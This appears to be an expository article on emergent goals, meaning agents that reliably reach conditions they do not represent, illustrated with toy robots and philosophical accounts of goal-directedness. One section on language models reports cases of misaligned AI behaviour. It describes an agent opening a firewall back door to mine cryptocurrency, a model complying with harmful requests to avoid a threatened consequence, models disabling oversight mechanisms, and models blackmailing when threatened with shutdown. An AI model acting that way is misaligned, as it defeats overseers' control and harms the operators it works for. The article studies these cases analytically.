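# Emergent goals: how an agent can meet a goal it does not represent, and what can be verified from outside

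## What it means to meet a goal without representing it

An emergent goal is a condition that an agent reliably brings about although nothing inside the agent stands for that condition. An agent here is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a robot or a computer program. The idea comes up in the design of simple robots, the study of animal behaviour and the philosophy of mind. It is false to explain how an agent meets an emergent goal the way people usually explain actions, by pointing to a result the actor had in mind. The term has no settled use, and writers in these fields disagree even about the word "goal".

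### The lamp robot

A robot stands on a row of nine cells, numbered 1 to 9 from left to right. A charger sits at cell 9 under a lamp, so each cell is brighter than the one to its left. The robot senses the light where it stands and on either side. Its only rule is to step toward the brighter side and stop when neither side is brighter than its own cell.

The robot reaches the charger from cell *s* in 9 − *s* steps. Each step brings it one cell closer, so eight steps are enough from anywhere on the row. If someone carries it from cell 9 back to cell 3, it returns in six steps. Yet nothing in the robot represents the charger. It has no charger sensor, no stored number 9 and no record of earlier trips, and it would make the same journey if someone removed the charger.

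A *goal* is a condition of the world toward which an agent's behaviour tends, whether or not the agent represents it. Here, being at the charger is a goal. A *policy* is the full assignment of actions to the situations an agent can meet. With the lamp at cell 9, the lamp robot's policy has nine entries: step right on cells 1 to 8, stop on cell 9. This list describes what the robot's one rule does in this room, but the robot does not contain the list. A "table robot" would contain it, and a "map robot" would store its target and plan a way there. A *subgoal* is a condition that, once met, helps the agent meet another goal, whether or not the agent knows it. For a robot that starts on cell 2, standing on cell 5 is a subgoal, because every route to the charger crosses that cell.

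A *represented goal* is one that an internal state of the agent stands for, and that state guides what the agent does. An *emergent goal* is one that the agent reliably meets, even after disturbances, without representing it. Requiring success after disturbances excludes agents that succeed only because the setup happens to suit them, such as a clockwork car that always rolls exactly eight cells. The car reaches the charger every time from cell 1 but overshoots it from cell 3.

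To say that an agent "reliably" meets a goal, we have to specify the range of conditions in which it does so. The lamp robot still reaches the charger if someone moves the robot. But if someone moves the lamp to cell 4 and leaves the charger where it was, the robot goes to cell 4 and stays there until its battery is flat. Being at the charger is therefore an emergent goal of this robot only in rooms where the lamp and charger stay together. The robot meets the goal of being at the brightest cell in a wider range of rooms.

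### When an internal state is a representation

An internal state represents something if it stands for that thing, guides what the agent does, and can be wrong. A scratch shaped like a 9 on a robot's casing is not a representation, because it does not guide what the robot does. A worn wheel that pulls the robot to one side does affect its movement, but the wear does not stand for anything, so it cannot be wrong.

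The possibility of error is the most useful of these marks of representation. If a map robot stores "charger at 9" and someone moves the charger to cell 4, the entry becomes false and the robot drives to the wrong place because of it. The lamp robot also ends up in the wrong place if someone moves the charger without the lamp, but no state inside it has become false. Its light readings are correct and its rule works as before, so only the observer's expectation that it would reach the charger is mistaken.

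The essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* makes the same point with a machine that fires at whatever its camera registers as blue. Behind colour-inverting lenses, the machine fires at yellow things and never corrects itself, because its program has no instructions for adjusting to new lenses. A version with human-level intelligence would notice that it was failing at its original goal. The simple machine can't, because noticing a failure requires an internal standard to compare the result against.

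"Not represented" always concerns a particular condition. The lamp robot arguably does represent brightness: a torch held against its left sensor produces a misleading reading, and the robot steps the wrong way. What it lacks is a representation of the charger. An agent can even keep a map and still lack any representation of its goal, as an example from the design of artificial agents brings out. Kowalski (2010), in *Computational Logic and Human Thinking*, imagines a robot on a mission to look for life on Mars. It has four rules:

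- if the place ahead is clear and new, go there;
- if the place ahead is clear but the robot has been there before, turn right;
- if there is an obstacle without signs of life, turn right;
- if there is an obstacle with signs of life, report it to mission control and turn right.

The robot also keeps a database of coordinates for its present position and the places it has visited. These entries meet all the tests for representation. "At (1, 0)" stands for a place, helps determine which rule applies, and would be false if the wheels had spun in the sand without moving the robot. But no entry or rule represents finding life as a goal. Reporting is just another action, like turning right. The designers wanted the robot to find life, and it does so, in Kowalski's words, "as an emergent property" of its behaviour.

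In his worked example, the robot moves forward twice, turns right three times and then reports life to its north. He leaves the next steps to the reader. Finding life does not change what the robot does next. With obstacles or ground it has already covered on every side, the rules keep it turning on the spot, and it reports the same life again after every full turn.

An agent built from if-then rules can also represent a goal explicitly. *The Louse and the Mars Explorer*, an earlier version of Kowalski's chapter, describes rules that work on memory entries of the form "I want" followed by a goal. One rule adds an entry for wanting to be near the cheese, but only if the memory already holds an entry for wanting the cheese. Such an agent may therefore have represented goals or emergent ones, and telling which requires examining what its rules and memory entries are about.

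### McFarland's three kinds of system

David McFarland, an animal behaviour scientist, distinguished three ways a system can relate to a goal in his book *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*. The definitions below are based on *Guilty Robots* (2009), a blog post about the book, and the everyday examples are based on *Goal attaining systems* (2011), a reader's summary.

- A **goal-achieving** system can change its behaviour, for instance by stopping, when it has achieved a certain goal. A doorbell buzzer is an example. On the nine cells, this would be a robot that wanders at random and switches off its motor when it touches the charger.
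- A **goal-seeking** system works toward a goal "without the goal being represented within the system", in McFarland's words. A marble spinning in a bowl eventually comes to rest at the bottom. The lamp robot belongs here.
- A **goal-directed** system has a representation of the goal, and that representation informs its behaviour. A thermostat is an example, and so is a person making a plan. The map robot belongs here.

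Emergent goals fall under goal-seeking, though the marble fits that class awkwardly. It represents nothing and returns to the bottom of the bowl after any moderate push, but gravity and the shape of the bowl bring it back. The marble itself takes no actions, so it has no policy assigning actions to situations. *Guilty Robots* describes goal-seeking systems as designed to work toward their goals, which fits the lamp robot better than the marble.

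The thermostat looks odd for a different reason, since it shares a class with human planners. Its setting qualifies as a representation by the marks above. A dial at 20 stands for a temperature and determines when the heating comes on, and a dial with misplaced markings is wrong. Kowalski describes a thermostat with two rules, which turn the heat on when the room is more than two degrees below the target and off when it is more than two degrees above. He adds that nobody would say the device has a mind that consciously works through these rules. This is consistent with McFarland's scheme, because representing a goal requires a state with the right role, which is much less than conscious thought about the goal.

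In *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* (McFarland, Montefiore and colleagues, 1989), McFarland questioned the need for the concepts of goal-directed and intentional behaviour, at least in the scientific study of animals. Alan Montefiore, one of the philosophers in the debate, argued that nobody can explain the meaningful use of language without them.

### The designer's objective and the agent's goal

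A *design objective* is what someone built or trained an agent to do well at, or what selection favoured in it. It may differ from the agent's own goal. The builder of the lamp robot wanted it to keep its battery charged, but the robot's behaviour tends toward the brightest cell. This takes it to the charger while the lamp hangs there, but not after someone moves the lamp elsewhere.

Discussions of emergent goals often blur the difference between what the designer wants and what the agent's behaviour tends toward. Kowalski writes that designers commonly build agents with no explicit representation of their higher-level goals, so that the designer is aware of "the agent's goals" and the agent is not. These goals are what the designer wants. Suppose that the Mars robot's recognition module mistakes a certain kind of rock for life. The robot will then report those rocks every time. Its behaviour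 tends toward reporting whatever the module flags, not toward the designers' objective of discovering life.

Natural selection can supply a design objective without a designer. Kowalski compares rules such as "if there is an emergency then run away" to the products of evolution, and says their ultimate goal of letting the agent survive and prosper is "emergent rather than explicit". An animal with this reflex does not need a state that represents its survival.

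A represented goal can differ from the design objective just as easily. If the builder of a map robot mistypes the goal as 8 instead of 9, the robot clearly represents a goal that nobody intended.

In the literature, "emergent" can also mean that nobody designed a behaviour, whether or not the system represents a goal. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses "implicit agency" for agent-like behaviour that emerges from an AI system without anyone having designed it. The term would cover an AI system's pursuit of an unplanned goal, even if the system represented that goal in detail, but it does not cover the lamp robot, whose builder knew what the lamp was for.

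Other writers use "goal" only for represented goals. Wiegman (2020), in *Emotional Actions Without Goals*, defines a goal as a unified representation that sets the criteria for selecting behaviour and the conditions under which an action counts as satisfied. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* requires both an explicit representation of the goal and an explicit process that optimises it. On either account, the lamp robot has no goal, and "emergent goal" in Kowalski's sense is close to a contradiction.

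In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama treat goals as temporary attractors rather than stored targets. These attractors are states toward which the interplay of sensing and movement settles for a time. They require, among other things, that the agent initiate an action in relation to the goal and that it compensate for perturbations or switch to other strategies. The lamp robot clearly compensates when someone displaces it, but it is doubtful that it initiates anything. All these writers could agree on every fact about the robot and still disagree about whether it has a goal, so a claim about emergent goals is clear only if it clearly defines "goal".

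### The two halves of the claim

An agent has an emergent goal if it meets the goal without representing it. Kowalski illustrates the difference between meeting a goal and representing it by retelling Aesop's fable of the fox and the crow. The fox praises the crow, the crow sings and drops its cheese, and the fox picks the cheese up. An onlooker sees the same events whether the fox planned them or just has two reflexes, one to praise any crow with cheese and one to pick up any cheese nearby. If the fox has only the reflexes, getting the cheese is an indirect effect of them.

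An observer can test whether the agent meets the goal by watching how it behaves from many starting points and after many disturbances. With only nine cells, the observer can try every start and displace the robot a few times, without opening it. A single success is weak evidence, because a robot that moves from cell 8 to cell 9 might be following almost any rule. A failure within the stated range counts heavily against the claim that the agent meets the goal.

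Evidence that the agent does not represent the goal has to come from examining its internal states or from someone who knows how it works. A map robot with the correct target makes the same nine journeys as the lamp robot, step for step, so an observer cannot use those journeys to tell the two apart. The investigator needs an inventory of the agent's internal states and a reason to think that none of them stands for the goal. The lamp robot's inventory is three light readings and a comparison. A complete inventory is not feasible for a large neural network, and an investigator who finds no representation may have looked for the wrong kind.

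Psychology has a similar division. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes explanation by desires as a two-stage process. An observer first interprets a piece of behaviour as a means to a future state, given the circumstances, and then attributes to the actor a representation of that state. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which predicts a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, draws on the same habit of explanation. Someone who says that the lamp robot has an emergent goal accepts the first-stage interpretation but denies that the robot represents the state. That denial needs its own evidence, because stopping after the first stage leaves the question of representation open.

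*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) divides research on complex agents in the same way, into behavioural probing, which estimates goal-directedness from what an agent does, and mechanistic probing, which looks for goals in a model's internal states. It finds technical and conceptual problems in both and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This causes little trouble for the nine cells, because the answers follow once an observer has named the condition, the range of disturbances and the test for representation. With a larger agent, reasonable observers may make each of these choices differently and can then reach different verdicts on the same agent.

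## How to build an agent that meets a goal it does not store

The designer of an agent can know what is inside it in a way that an onlooker cannot. They can work out the right action for every situation in advance and store only those actions in the agent, or combine simple reactions that together achieve the goal. The designer can also use selection or training to produce the agent, but must then examine it to find out what it contains.

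### Working out the behaviour in advance

The map robot stores the charger's cell as its target. It steps right if its position is lower than the target, steps left if it is higher, and stays if the two are equal. To turn it into the table robot, the designer sets the target to 9, works out the map robot's move on each of the nine cells and writes the moves in a table: "right" for cells 1 to 8, "stay" for cell 9. The designer then removes the target and the rule that used it. The table robot senses which cell it is on, looks up the entry and carries it out. It makes the same journeys as the map robot. The entry for cell 3 is "right" because the charger lies further right, but that reason appears only in the designer's calculation.

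*Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (Kaelbling and Rosenschein, 1990) describes a general method for building such agents, called the situated-automata approach. The designer reasons about facts and goals in a formal language, and a compiler translates this description into a circuit that contains none of the reasoning.

The approach depends on a definition of information that does not require symbols. A variable *x* in the machine carries the information that *p*, written K(*x*, *p*), if *p* is true in every possible state of the world in which *x* has its present value. If the charger can only be at cell 9, a position reading of 9 carries the information that the robot is at the charger. But if someone can move the charger, the same reading carries only the information that the robot is on cell 9. The robot is the same in both cases, but the designer assumes different things about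 the world.

*Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a 1994 overview, gives an example. The designer states that it is raining whenever a certain input bit is on, that the ground is wet whenever it is raining, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out. From these statements, the compiler builds a very simple circuit that contains no statement about rain but has an output bit that is on only when the ground is wet.

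Kaelbling and Rosenschein treat goals in a similar way. A *static* goal is a statement that the designer builds the agent's behaviour to make true. They call it "nothing more than a specification" and consider it somewhat superfluous to attribute it to the agent. A *dynamic* goal can change while the agent runs, so some variable inside the agent has to carry it. They define dynamic goals with the help of a fixed top-level goal N, for "Nirvana". A variable *x* has the goal *p* if it carries the information that *p* implies N:

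G(*x*, *p*) = K(*x*, *p* → N)

Subgoals follow from this definition. Suppose *x* has the goal *q* and carries the information that *p* implies *q*. Then *x* also carries the information that *p* implies N, so by definition it has the goal *p*. Kaelbling and Rosenschein compare committing to a subgoal with forgetting. In their example, a hungry agent has a sandwich in the right drawer and an apple in the left. It commits to opening the right drawer when the variable that controls its actions no longer carries the information that the left drawer also holds food. The table robot is an extreme case because it keeps only the next step.

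Gapps, a compiler for actions, starts from a static goal and a set of rules that reduce goals to simpler goals or to actions. For example, one rule reduces the goal of being at a place to moving toward it if the robot is facing it, and to facing it otherwise. Gapps applies these rules until it has a list of conditions, each with an action. The finished circuit outputs the action for the first true condition on the list.

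Such a circuit can produce flexible behaviour. In one example, a robot can push blocks and talk. Its highest priority is not to crash, its next is to get a block into room 3, and its lowest is not to bother people. Normally it pushes the block. If the block is in a corner, pushing it would make the robot touch a wall, so the robot gives up its lowest priority and asks someone to move the block. Once the block is out of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing. Gapps did all the processing of goals before the robot started running, even though the robot looks as if it is weighing them.

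The main gains are speed and provable behavior. The 1994 overview notes that the designer can prove a limit on the time the machine needs to respond. Maes writes in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* that Kaelbling and Rosenschein accept only yes-or-no goals and sensor readings, which rules out some agents but lets the designer prove that the circuit selects the right actions.

These proofs don't guarantee progress toward a goal that the agent should achieve, because Gapps accepts any action that still allows the goal to come true eventually. In one example, a program has to put block *a* on *b* and *b* on *c* before time 2. If *b* is on *c* at time 0 and both *a* and *b* are clear, the program permits putting *a* on *b*, but it also permits putting *a* on the table, because there is still time to move it onto *b* afterward. If the blocks start in an arrangement that needs more than two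 moves, the program has no applicable action, and the circuit outputs an error to alert the programmer.

A moved charger causes a failure that is much harder to notice. Suppose that someone moves the charger from cell 9 to cell 4. The map robot needs one change, a new target of 4. The table needs six:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger at 9 | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | right | stay |
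| Charger at 4 | right | right | right | stay | left | left | left | left | left |

Moving the charger by *d* cells requires changing *d* + 1 entries in the table, but only one number in the map robot. Until someone edits the table, the robot still walks to cell 9 and stays there. The table has an entry for every cell, so no error appears, and the first sign of trouble is a flat battery. If the designer corrects every entry except the one for cell 6, a robot coming from the right steps back and forth between cells 6 and 7 forever.

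The designer could prepare for all nine charger positions with a table of 81 entries and a sensor that reports the charger's cell. But the sensor reading would stand for the charger's cell and help to select the action, making the robot much more like the map robot. Working out every case in advance is impractical in larger worlds, so Kaelbling and Rosenschein suggest running a planner alongside the circuit. Their example robot follows a plan once it has one. Until then it sits still, or heads toward its destination if time is short.

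### Combining simple reactions

In the mid-1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced his subsumption architecture, in which a robot is built from modules that run in parallel, each connecting sensors directly to motors for one small task. When modules conflict, "suppression wires" let one override another. The dominant view at the time, as Gat recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), was that a mobile robot needed a sensing system, a planning system and an execution system.

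Maes, who worked at the MIT Media Laboratory, illustrates the approach with a robot that patrols offices. It has separate modules for avoiding obstacles, recognising and going through doors, and following walls. Avoiding obstacles overrides going through doors, which overrides following walls. The robot therefore follows a wall until it detects a door, then goes through it unless something is in the way. It has no map of the building and no stored goal of visiting every office, though it will seem systematic to an observer. Maes writes that in such architectures the goals typically exist only in the designer's mind, if they exist at all.

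Maes calls a useful ability emergent functionality when it comes from the interaction of parts, or of an agent and its environment. Her example is a wall-following robot built by Maja Matarić. One module steers the robot toward the wall when the distance is above a threshold, and another steers it away when the distance is below a threshold. Together they keep the robot moving alongside the wall, though neither module follows walls by itself. The notes *Situated Activity* make the same point about repetition, using a simulated character that runs away when something chases it and kicks through any wall it runs into. These two rules together produce a loop of running and kicking that neither rule describes.

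Luc Steels, who also studied emergent functionality, worked on robots that learn to stay alive. According to *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, by Botelho, Nunes and colleagues, these robots rely only on mechanisms that keep internal variables within specified values. Battery level could be one such variable. If a robot seeks the charger whenever the level falls below a stored limit, it will keep running, although nothing in it represents survival. But the limit works like a thermostat setting, so the robot arguably represents a goal for its battery level, and only survival is an emergent goal.

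Maes's own agents also combine the two. She builds them from modules that each have preconditions, expected results and an activation level. A compiler links the modules into a network through which activation spreads. *Maes Nets*, a set of university teaching notes, explains that goals and observed facts feed activation into the network, and a module carries out its action once it has enough activation. Suppose a robot has a "dock" module, which requires being at the charger and results in a full battery, and an "approach" module, which results in being at the charger. A low battery strengthens the goal of having a full battery. This activates "dock", and because the robot is not yet at the charger, activation passes to "approach". The robot drives to the charger and then docks.

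No module chooses the order of these actions, so the choice of action is emergent. But Maes says that her network explicitly represents the agent's goals, with strengths that vary over time, such as an artificial animal's hunger level or a robot's motivation to recharge. Her agents can therefore change priorities as they run, whereas implicit goals stay fixed unless someone reprograms the agent.

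In *Situated Action*, the psychologist Alonso Vera and the AI pioneer Herbert Simon dispute the wider claim that such robots do without representation. They argue that the systems usually cited as examples are "thoroughly symbolic (and representational)", and that to the extent they are not, they are unlikely to extend to complex tasks. The first point is compatible with emergent goals. Maes writes that an obstacle module might use one bit to represent whether something is within a critical range, but a robot with that bit can still have nothing that represents the goal of visiting every office. The second point is harder to answer, because Maes reports that scaling most of these architectures to larger problems is "a disaster". When designers work out by hand which module should override which, the wiring becomes tangled and hard to debug.

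These robots react quickly on smaller problems because they spend no time building a model or searching for a plan. They also tend to degrade gradually when a part breaks, since no single part controls the rest. Their characteristic failure is to keep repeating actions that have proved useless, which Maes explains can happen because these architectures keep no central state.

This is easy to reproduce on the nine cells by giving the lamp robot a module that makes it step back whenever it bumps into something, and putting a heavy box on cell 6. A robot that starts on cell 1 follows the light to cell 5, hits the box and steps back to cell 4. It then follows the light to cell 5 again, and keeps repeating this until the battery is flat. Each module works correctly, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. An onlooker would notice the repetition quickly, unlike the table robot's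 silent wait at an empty cell.

A paper in the *Proceedings of the Fourth International Cognitive Robotics* workshop describes the usual remedy, which is to add monitors that check whether the behaviours are progressing toward their intended goals. It proposes writing these monitors in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. A monitor for the lamp robot might check that the robot reaches the charger within eight steps. But to detect failure, the monitor needs a description of being at the charger, and if its output also changes what the robot does, the robot now represents the goal.

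### Leaving the design to selection or training

In *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational*, Inman Harvey, who evolves robots at the University of Sussex, starts with a toy vehicle that a person can easily design. It has two light sensors at the front. Each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, turning it faster in brighter light. Light from the left speeds up the right wheel, which turns the vehicle toward the light. The vehicle will also follow a moving lamp. For more complicated behaviour, Harvey uses an artificial version of natural selection to design the wiring.

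The process starts with random strings of 0s and 1s. The designers specify how each string translates into a robot's control network, then choose a test and how to score it. The score could reward anything measurable, even keeping commitments. Robots with higher scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation, whose strings combine those of their parents with random changes, and the cycle repeats. The individual robot never receives its score. If an evolved robot heads for a light, it does so because robots with similar wiring scored well, but it need not store that history as a reason for what it does.

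In one of Harvey's examples, designers want a robot that crosses a crowded floor without hitting anything, and they score each robot by how far it travels in a fixed time. The scores rise over the generations, but typically because the robots spin rapidly in tight circles. Distance is only a stand-in for what the designers want, so useless behaviour can score highly, and someone who looked only at the scores would miss the failure. To get the intended behaviour, the designers have to give more credit for fairly straight movement and less for tight turns.

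The range of tests matters as much as the score. Suppose selection works on table robots for the nine cells, with the charger at cell 9. Each entry can be "left", "right" or "stay", which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 possible tables. A robot passes a trial if it reaches the charger and stays there, and fails if it steps off the row. If the trials start from every cell, exactly one table passes them all. If they start only from cells 5 to 9, the entries for cells 1 to 4 make no difference, so 3⁴ = 81 tables pass. Only one of those 81 gets the robot to the charger from cell 1. The selected table doesn't show which starting cells the trials covered, so any failure from an untested cell stays hidden until someone starts the robot there.

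Selection can also produce agents that cope with change. Harvey cites simulated agents that relearn which landmark indicates their target when the link changes unexpectedly. He also cites a robot that adjusts to inverted vision, much as people get used to inverting glasses. In another experiment, identical robots worked out different roles in a joint task. Researchers who analyze the evolved networks typically find no planning module and no obvious placeholders for external objects. This is some evidence that the robots meet goals they do not represent, but Harvey also says that it is often difficult, and may be impossible, to work out how an evolved network works. Researchers could easily miss a representation in such a network if it took an unfamiliar form.

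Large language models, neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text, raise the same problem on a much larger scale. The AI safety organisation LawZero uses the term implicit agency for agent-like behaviour that nobody designed, and traces it to two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word of text written by people. Since people often express goals, the model learns to imitate goal-directed writing. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for results such as solving mathematical problems, which LawZero argues pushes it toward behaving as a coherent agent that strategises to reach its goals. Agency is explicit when engineers put a model in a loop that prompts it to keep acting until a task is done, because what keeps it going is visible in the system's design.

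LawZero's main example from outside a laboratory is an AI agent at Alibaba. In December 2025, Alibaba researchers reported that the agent had connected to an outside address, in effect creating a back door in the company's firewall, and had used company processors to mine cryptocurrency. The company's security department noticed first. The incident shows that training can produce elaborate behaviour that nobody asked for, but it does not show whether the agent represented mining as a goal.

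In other cases a representation seems likely. LawZero describes a study in which Claude Opus 3's written reasoning indicated that it complied with harmful requests only to avoid a threatened consequence. If that reasoning guided its answers, the model represented the goal of avoiding that consequence. Alexander Meinke and colleagues told models to pursue a goal "at all costs" while putting obstacles in their way. The main goal was in the prompt, but some models chose on their own to disable their oversight mechanisms as a means to it.

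LawZero acknowledges that these studies found signs of implicit agency without necessarily establishing where it comes from, and that some of the scenarios were contrived. In one, several models used blackmail when threatened with shutdown, but Claude stopped doing so when its instructions put ethical principles first. The studies are good evidence that nobody designed these behaviours, but much weaker evidence that the models do not represent the goals involved.

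### Discovering and adopting a goal

An agent can also start without a stored goal and acquire one by observing its own behaviour. Botelho and colleagues describe an agent with three components. The *executor* performs a task by following rules, without representing a goal. The *observer* senses the same states of the world, records the executor's actions and infers which goal they appear to serve. The *adopter* uses what the observer has learned to shape what the agent does next.

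The observer's method assumes that a successful run ends when the agent reaches its goal. It collects the facts that are true at the end of every run and leaves out those that never change. The test used three blocks, A, B and C, and four places on a table. The executor's task was to build a stack anywhere on the table, with A on B and B on C. It succeeded from all 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 possible starting arrangements.

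The final states had three changeable facts in common: A was on B, B was on C, and A was clear (nothing was on top of it). The stack's location was not among them because it varied from run to run. The observer also learned what each action requires and changes, and that B has to be on C before A goes on B. The researchers concede that A being clear is arguably not a goal. The top block of a finished stack is always clear, so A will be clear after every success, whether or not the agent's rules are directed at that. They suggest further experiments to separate goals from such by-products, but did not run them.

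At this stage the agent contains a description of its goal, but the description does not affect what the agent does to the blocks, so it fails one of the tests for a represented goal. This changes when the agent adopts the goal. The researchers gave the discovered goal and the learned descriptions of actions to a planning program. In one run, the executor had moved A from C onto B, then A from B to the table, then B onto C, and finally A onto B. Moving A straight to the table would have reduced the run from four moves to three, and the planner produced an improved sequence of this kind. Once the plan guides the agent, the goal is no longer emergent, because the agent acts on a state that represents the goal.

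Adopting a discovered goal lets the agent notice failure and look for new routes when conditions change. It also means that mistakes in discovery can misdirect the agent. In a room where the lamp and charger never move, every run of the lamp robot ends at cell 9, which is both the charger's cell and the brightest cell. The observer's method would return all three conditions together. If someone later moves the charger to cell 4 and leaves the lamp in place, no cell satisfies all three, and a planner would find no solution. If the robot had adopted only "at cell 9", it would pursue that goal without charging its battery, going to the wrong place just as the table robot would.

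The demonstration also assumed that the observer recognised each final state, every run succeeded, each action always had the same effects, and the sensors gave perfect access to everything relevant. Botelho and colleagues plan to relax these assumptions and to extend the work to persistent goals such as staying alive. A persistent goal has no final state, so the observer would have nothing to compare at the end of each run. The method would need a different way to find such goals, including keeping a battery charged.

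## Deciding whether the goal is the agent's own

An agent that discovers a goal and then plans around it clearly has that goal. The lamp robot plans nothing, so calling the charger its goal may only record what its builder or an onlooker finds interesting about its journeys. Philosophers, biologists and psychologists disagree about when a condition that a system reliably reaches is the system's own goal. Their answers are easiest to compare on the same four cases:

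- A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after any moderate push.
- The kidneys and muscles of a mammal keep its blood at about 90% water. The kidneys remove water from the blood, the muscles release water into it, and both rates change when the animal drinks or sweats.
- A heat-seeking missile measures how far a heat source lies from straight ahead and moves its fins to shrink that angle. If the aircraft turns, the missile turns too, and a hot flare may draw it away.
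- The lamp robot follows the light to the charger.

### Goals as represented ends

Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, gives the strictest answer. He reserves "goal" for an end that the agent represents and that regulates what it does. The agent compares this end with the world and looks for an action if they don't match. He calls the other purposes of behaviour "functions", which are effects that reinforce or select the behaviour that produced them, usually without anyone intending them. Tools also have functions, because people make and use them for something.

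His earlier paper *For a science of layered mechanisms* (2014) uses eating as an example. People eat because they are hungry, for pleasure or out of habit. Eating is useful because food supplies proteins and vitamins, but people learned this only recently and few eat for that reason. Goals and functions can even conflict. A defence lawyer may privately want the court to convict the client, although the lawyer's role is to prevent that. Anyone who inferred the lawyer's wishes from the role would get them wrong. Castelfranchi thinks psychologists often make this mistake by treating every visible purpose as a conscious or unconscious intention.

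The same distinction applies within a single device. A thermostat's set temperature is a true goal, because the system compares the room's temperature with it. Designers also arrange heating systems to waste little fuel, but no part of the system represents this aim or checks whether it is met. The 2014 paper therefore calls saving fuel a pseudo-goal.

By this standard the missile has a goal, because it compares the angle it measures with a target of zero. But its goal is to have the heat source straight ahead. Hitting an aircraft is a function its makers gave it. The lamp robot compares its light readings with each other rather than with a stored target, so reaching the charger is also only a function. The kidneys' work is only a function too, unless some part of the body holds a reference value as a thermostat does. The marble's return to the bottom is neither a goal nor a function.

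An emergent goal is therefore not a goal in Castelfranchi's vocabulary. This is partly a choice of words, but using "function" instead hides a difference between the lamp robot and the clockwork car that always rolls eight cells. The car also has the function of reaching the charger, because its maker built it for that, but only the lamp robot gets there from cell 3.

Automatic reactions that come with an expectation are harder to classify. Castelfranchi attributes them to rules he calls anticipatory classifiers, which link a condition to an action and an expected result. A driver may brake automatically and expect the car to slow down, and if it does, the success strengthens the rule. The driver represents a result that can fail to occur, but Castelfranchi denies that it is a true goal because the condition, rather than the expected result, triggers the action. He also describes a continuum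 between intentional goals and such classifiers. Stopping at a red light is a decision for a learner and a reflex for an experienced driver, but it becomes a decision again when an ambulance sounds its siren behind the car. Whether the driver has a goal therefore depends on how the driver's mind produces the action, which can change from one stop to another.

### Goals as conditions that behaviour restores

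On the systems view, a goal is a condition that a system reaches by various routes and restores after disturbances. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines the two marks of such a system without using the word "goal":

- *Plasticity*: the system achieves an outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- *Persistence*: if a disturbance within a certain range threatens the outcome, the system makes compensating changes that keep it on course.

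The lamp robot is plastic with respect to reaching cell 9, because it gets there from every cell. It is also persistent, because it walks back after someone carries it away. The clockwork car is neither plastic nor persistent.

Whether a system is goal-directed in this sense depends on how it works now, whatever its history. Tugby notes that a system could arguably have a goal even if the system came about by accident. A designer's intentions are not enough to determine its goal, since a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people against its designer's wishes. Similarly, the lamp robot follows the lamp even if its builder wanted it to do something else.

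The AI Alignment Forum entry *goal directedness* uses "implicit goal-directedness" for agents that have no internal representation of a goal but whose policies make the environment converge on certain states. The causal form of this idea concerns the mechanisms that make an outcome robust. Whether the system represents the outcome and why evolution favoured the mechanisms are separate questions. Emergent goals are implicit goals in this sense.

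The marble is a problem for the systems view because it meets both definitions. It reaches the bottom from any side of the bowl and returns after a push, yet few people would say that it has a goal. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. One response is to accept that marbles and pendulums have goals. But then almost everything that settles into a stable state would have a goal, and a faulty system would count as pursuing whatever wrong state it settled into.

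Another response is that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state. Bedau objects that some undiscovered organisms surely have goals that interest nobody, and that the view implies goals would not exist without humans. Also, caring about a marble does not give it a goal.

The remaining option is to add a condition that the marble fails. Bedau tests six, some of them proposed by the philosopher Ernest Nagel:

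| Extra condition | Bedau's objection |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, because both gravity and temperature affect it |
| At least two independent forces restore the end state | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes |
| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | The kidney system fails, because kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood |
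| Disturbing and restoring forces are independent | Most real goal-directed systems fail, because their corrections match the disturbances |
| They are independent apart from the balance that the system itself creates | The marble passes, because smashing the bowl destroys the balance |
| The link between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct | A sufficiently complicated pendulum passes |

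Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, offers a different condition. He interprets a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, a state that a system tends toward but can maintain only with a continuing supply of energy. This excludes a marble at rest, which needs no supply, and includes both the kidney system and the lamp robot, since the robot stops returning to the light when its battery is flat. But it also includes a vortex in a draining bath, which needs a steady flow of water and, like the marble, seems to have no goal.

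A narrower condition handles these examples better. It requires that a measurement of the error control energy from a separate source. The water content of the blood controls work done by the kidneys, the missile's angle reading controls its fins, and the lamp robot's light readings control a battery-powered motor. Nothing measures the position of the marble or the shape of the vortex. Bedau's most complicated pendulum swings above an electromagnet that runs on power from a waterfall, but the pendulum's position does not control the magnet. If someone added a sensor so that it did, the result would be a machine for holding a pendulum in place, and calling it goal-directed would no longer sound absurd. This condition is close to negative feedback, which early systems theorists associated with purposeful behaviour.

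Agents that fail to reach their goals remain a problem. A missile might overshoot its target every time, and a cat may crouch at a mousehole when no mouse comes out. Tugby explains that the cat's behaviour fits the goal of catching a mouse, but also the goal of catching a bird. An obvious solution is to define the goal by what the cat would have done if a mouse had appeared. Similarly, the lamp robot stands still on a dark row, but it would move if someone switched on the lamp. Tugby finds that the most obvious definitions of this kind either face counterexamples or become vacuous. He explores the possibility that goal-directedness is a real disposition, which a system can have without ever showing it.

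### Goals grounded in history or benefit

Evolutionary accounts define a trait's function by its history. The function of kidneys is to regulate the water in blood if selection preserved kidneys because doing so helped ancestors survive and reproduce. A diseased kidney keeps this function even when it no longer works, because its history has not changed. Evolutionary accounts therefore handle failure better than the systems view does.

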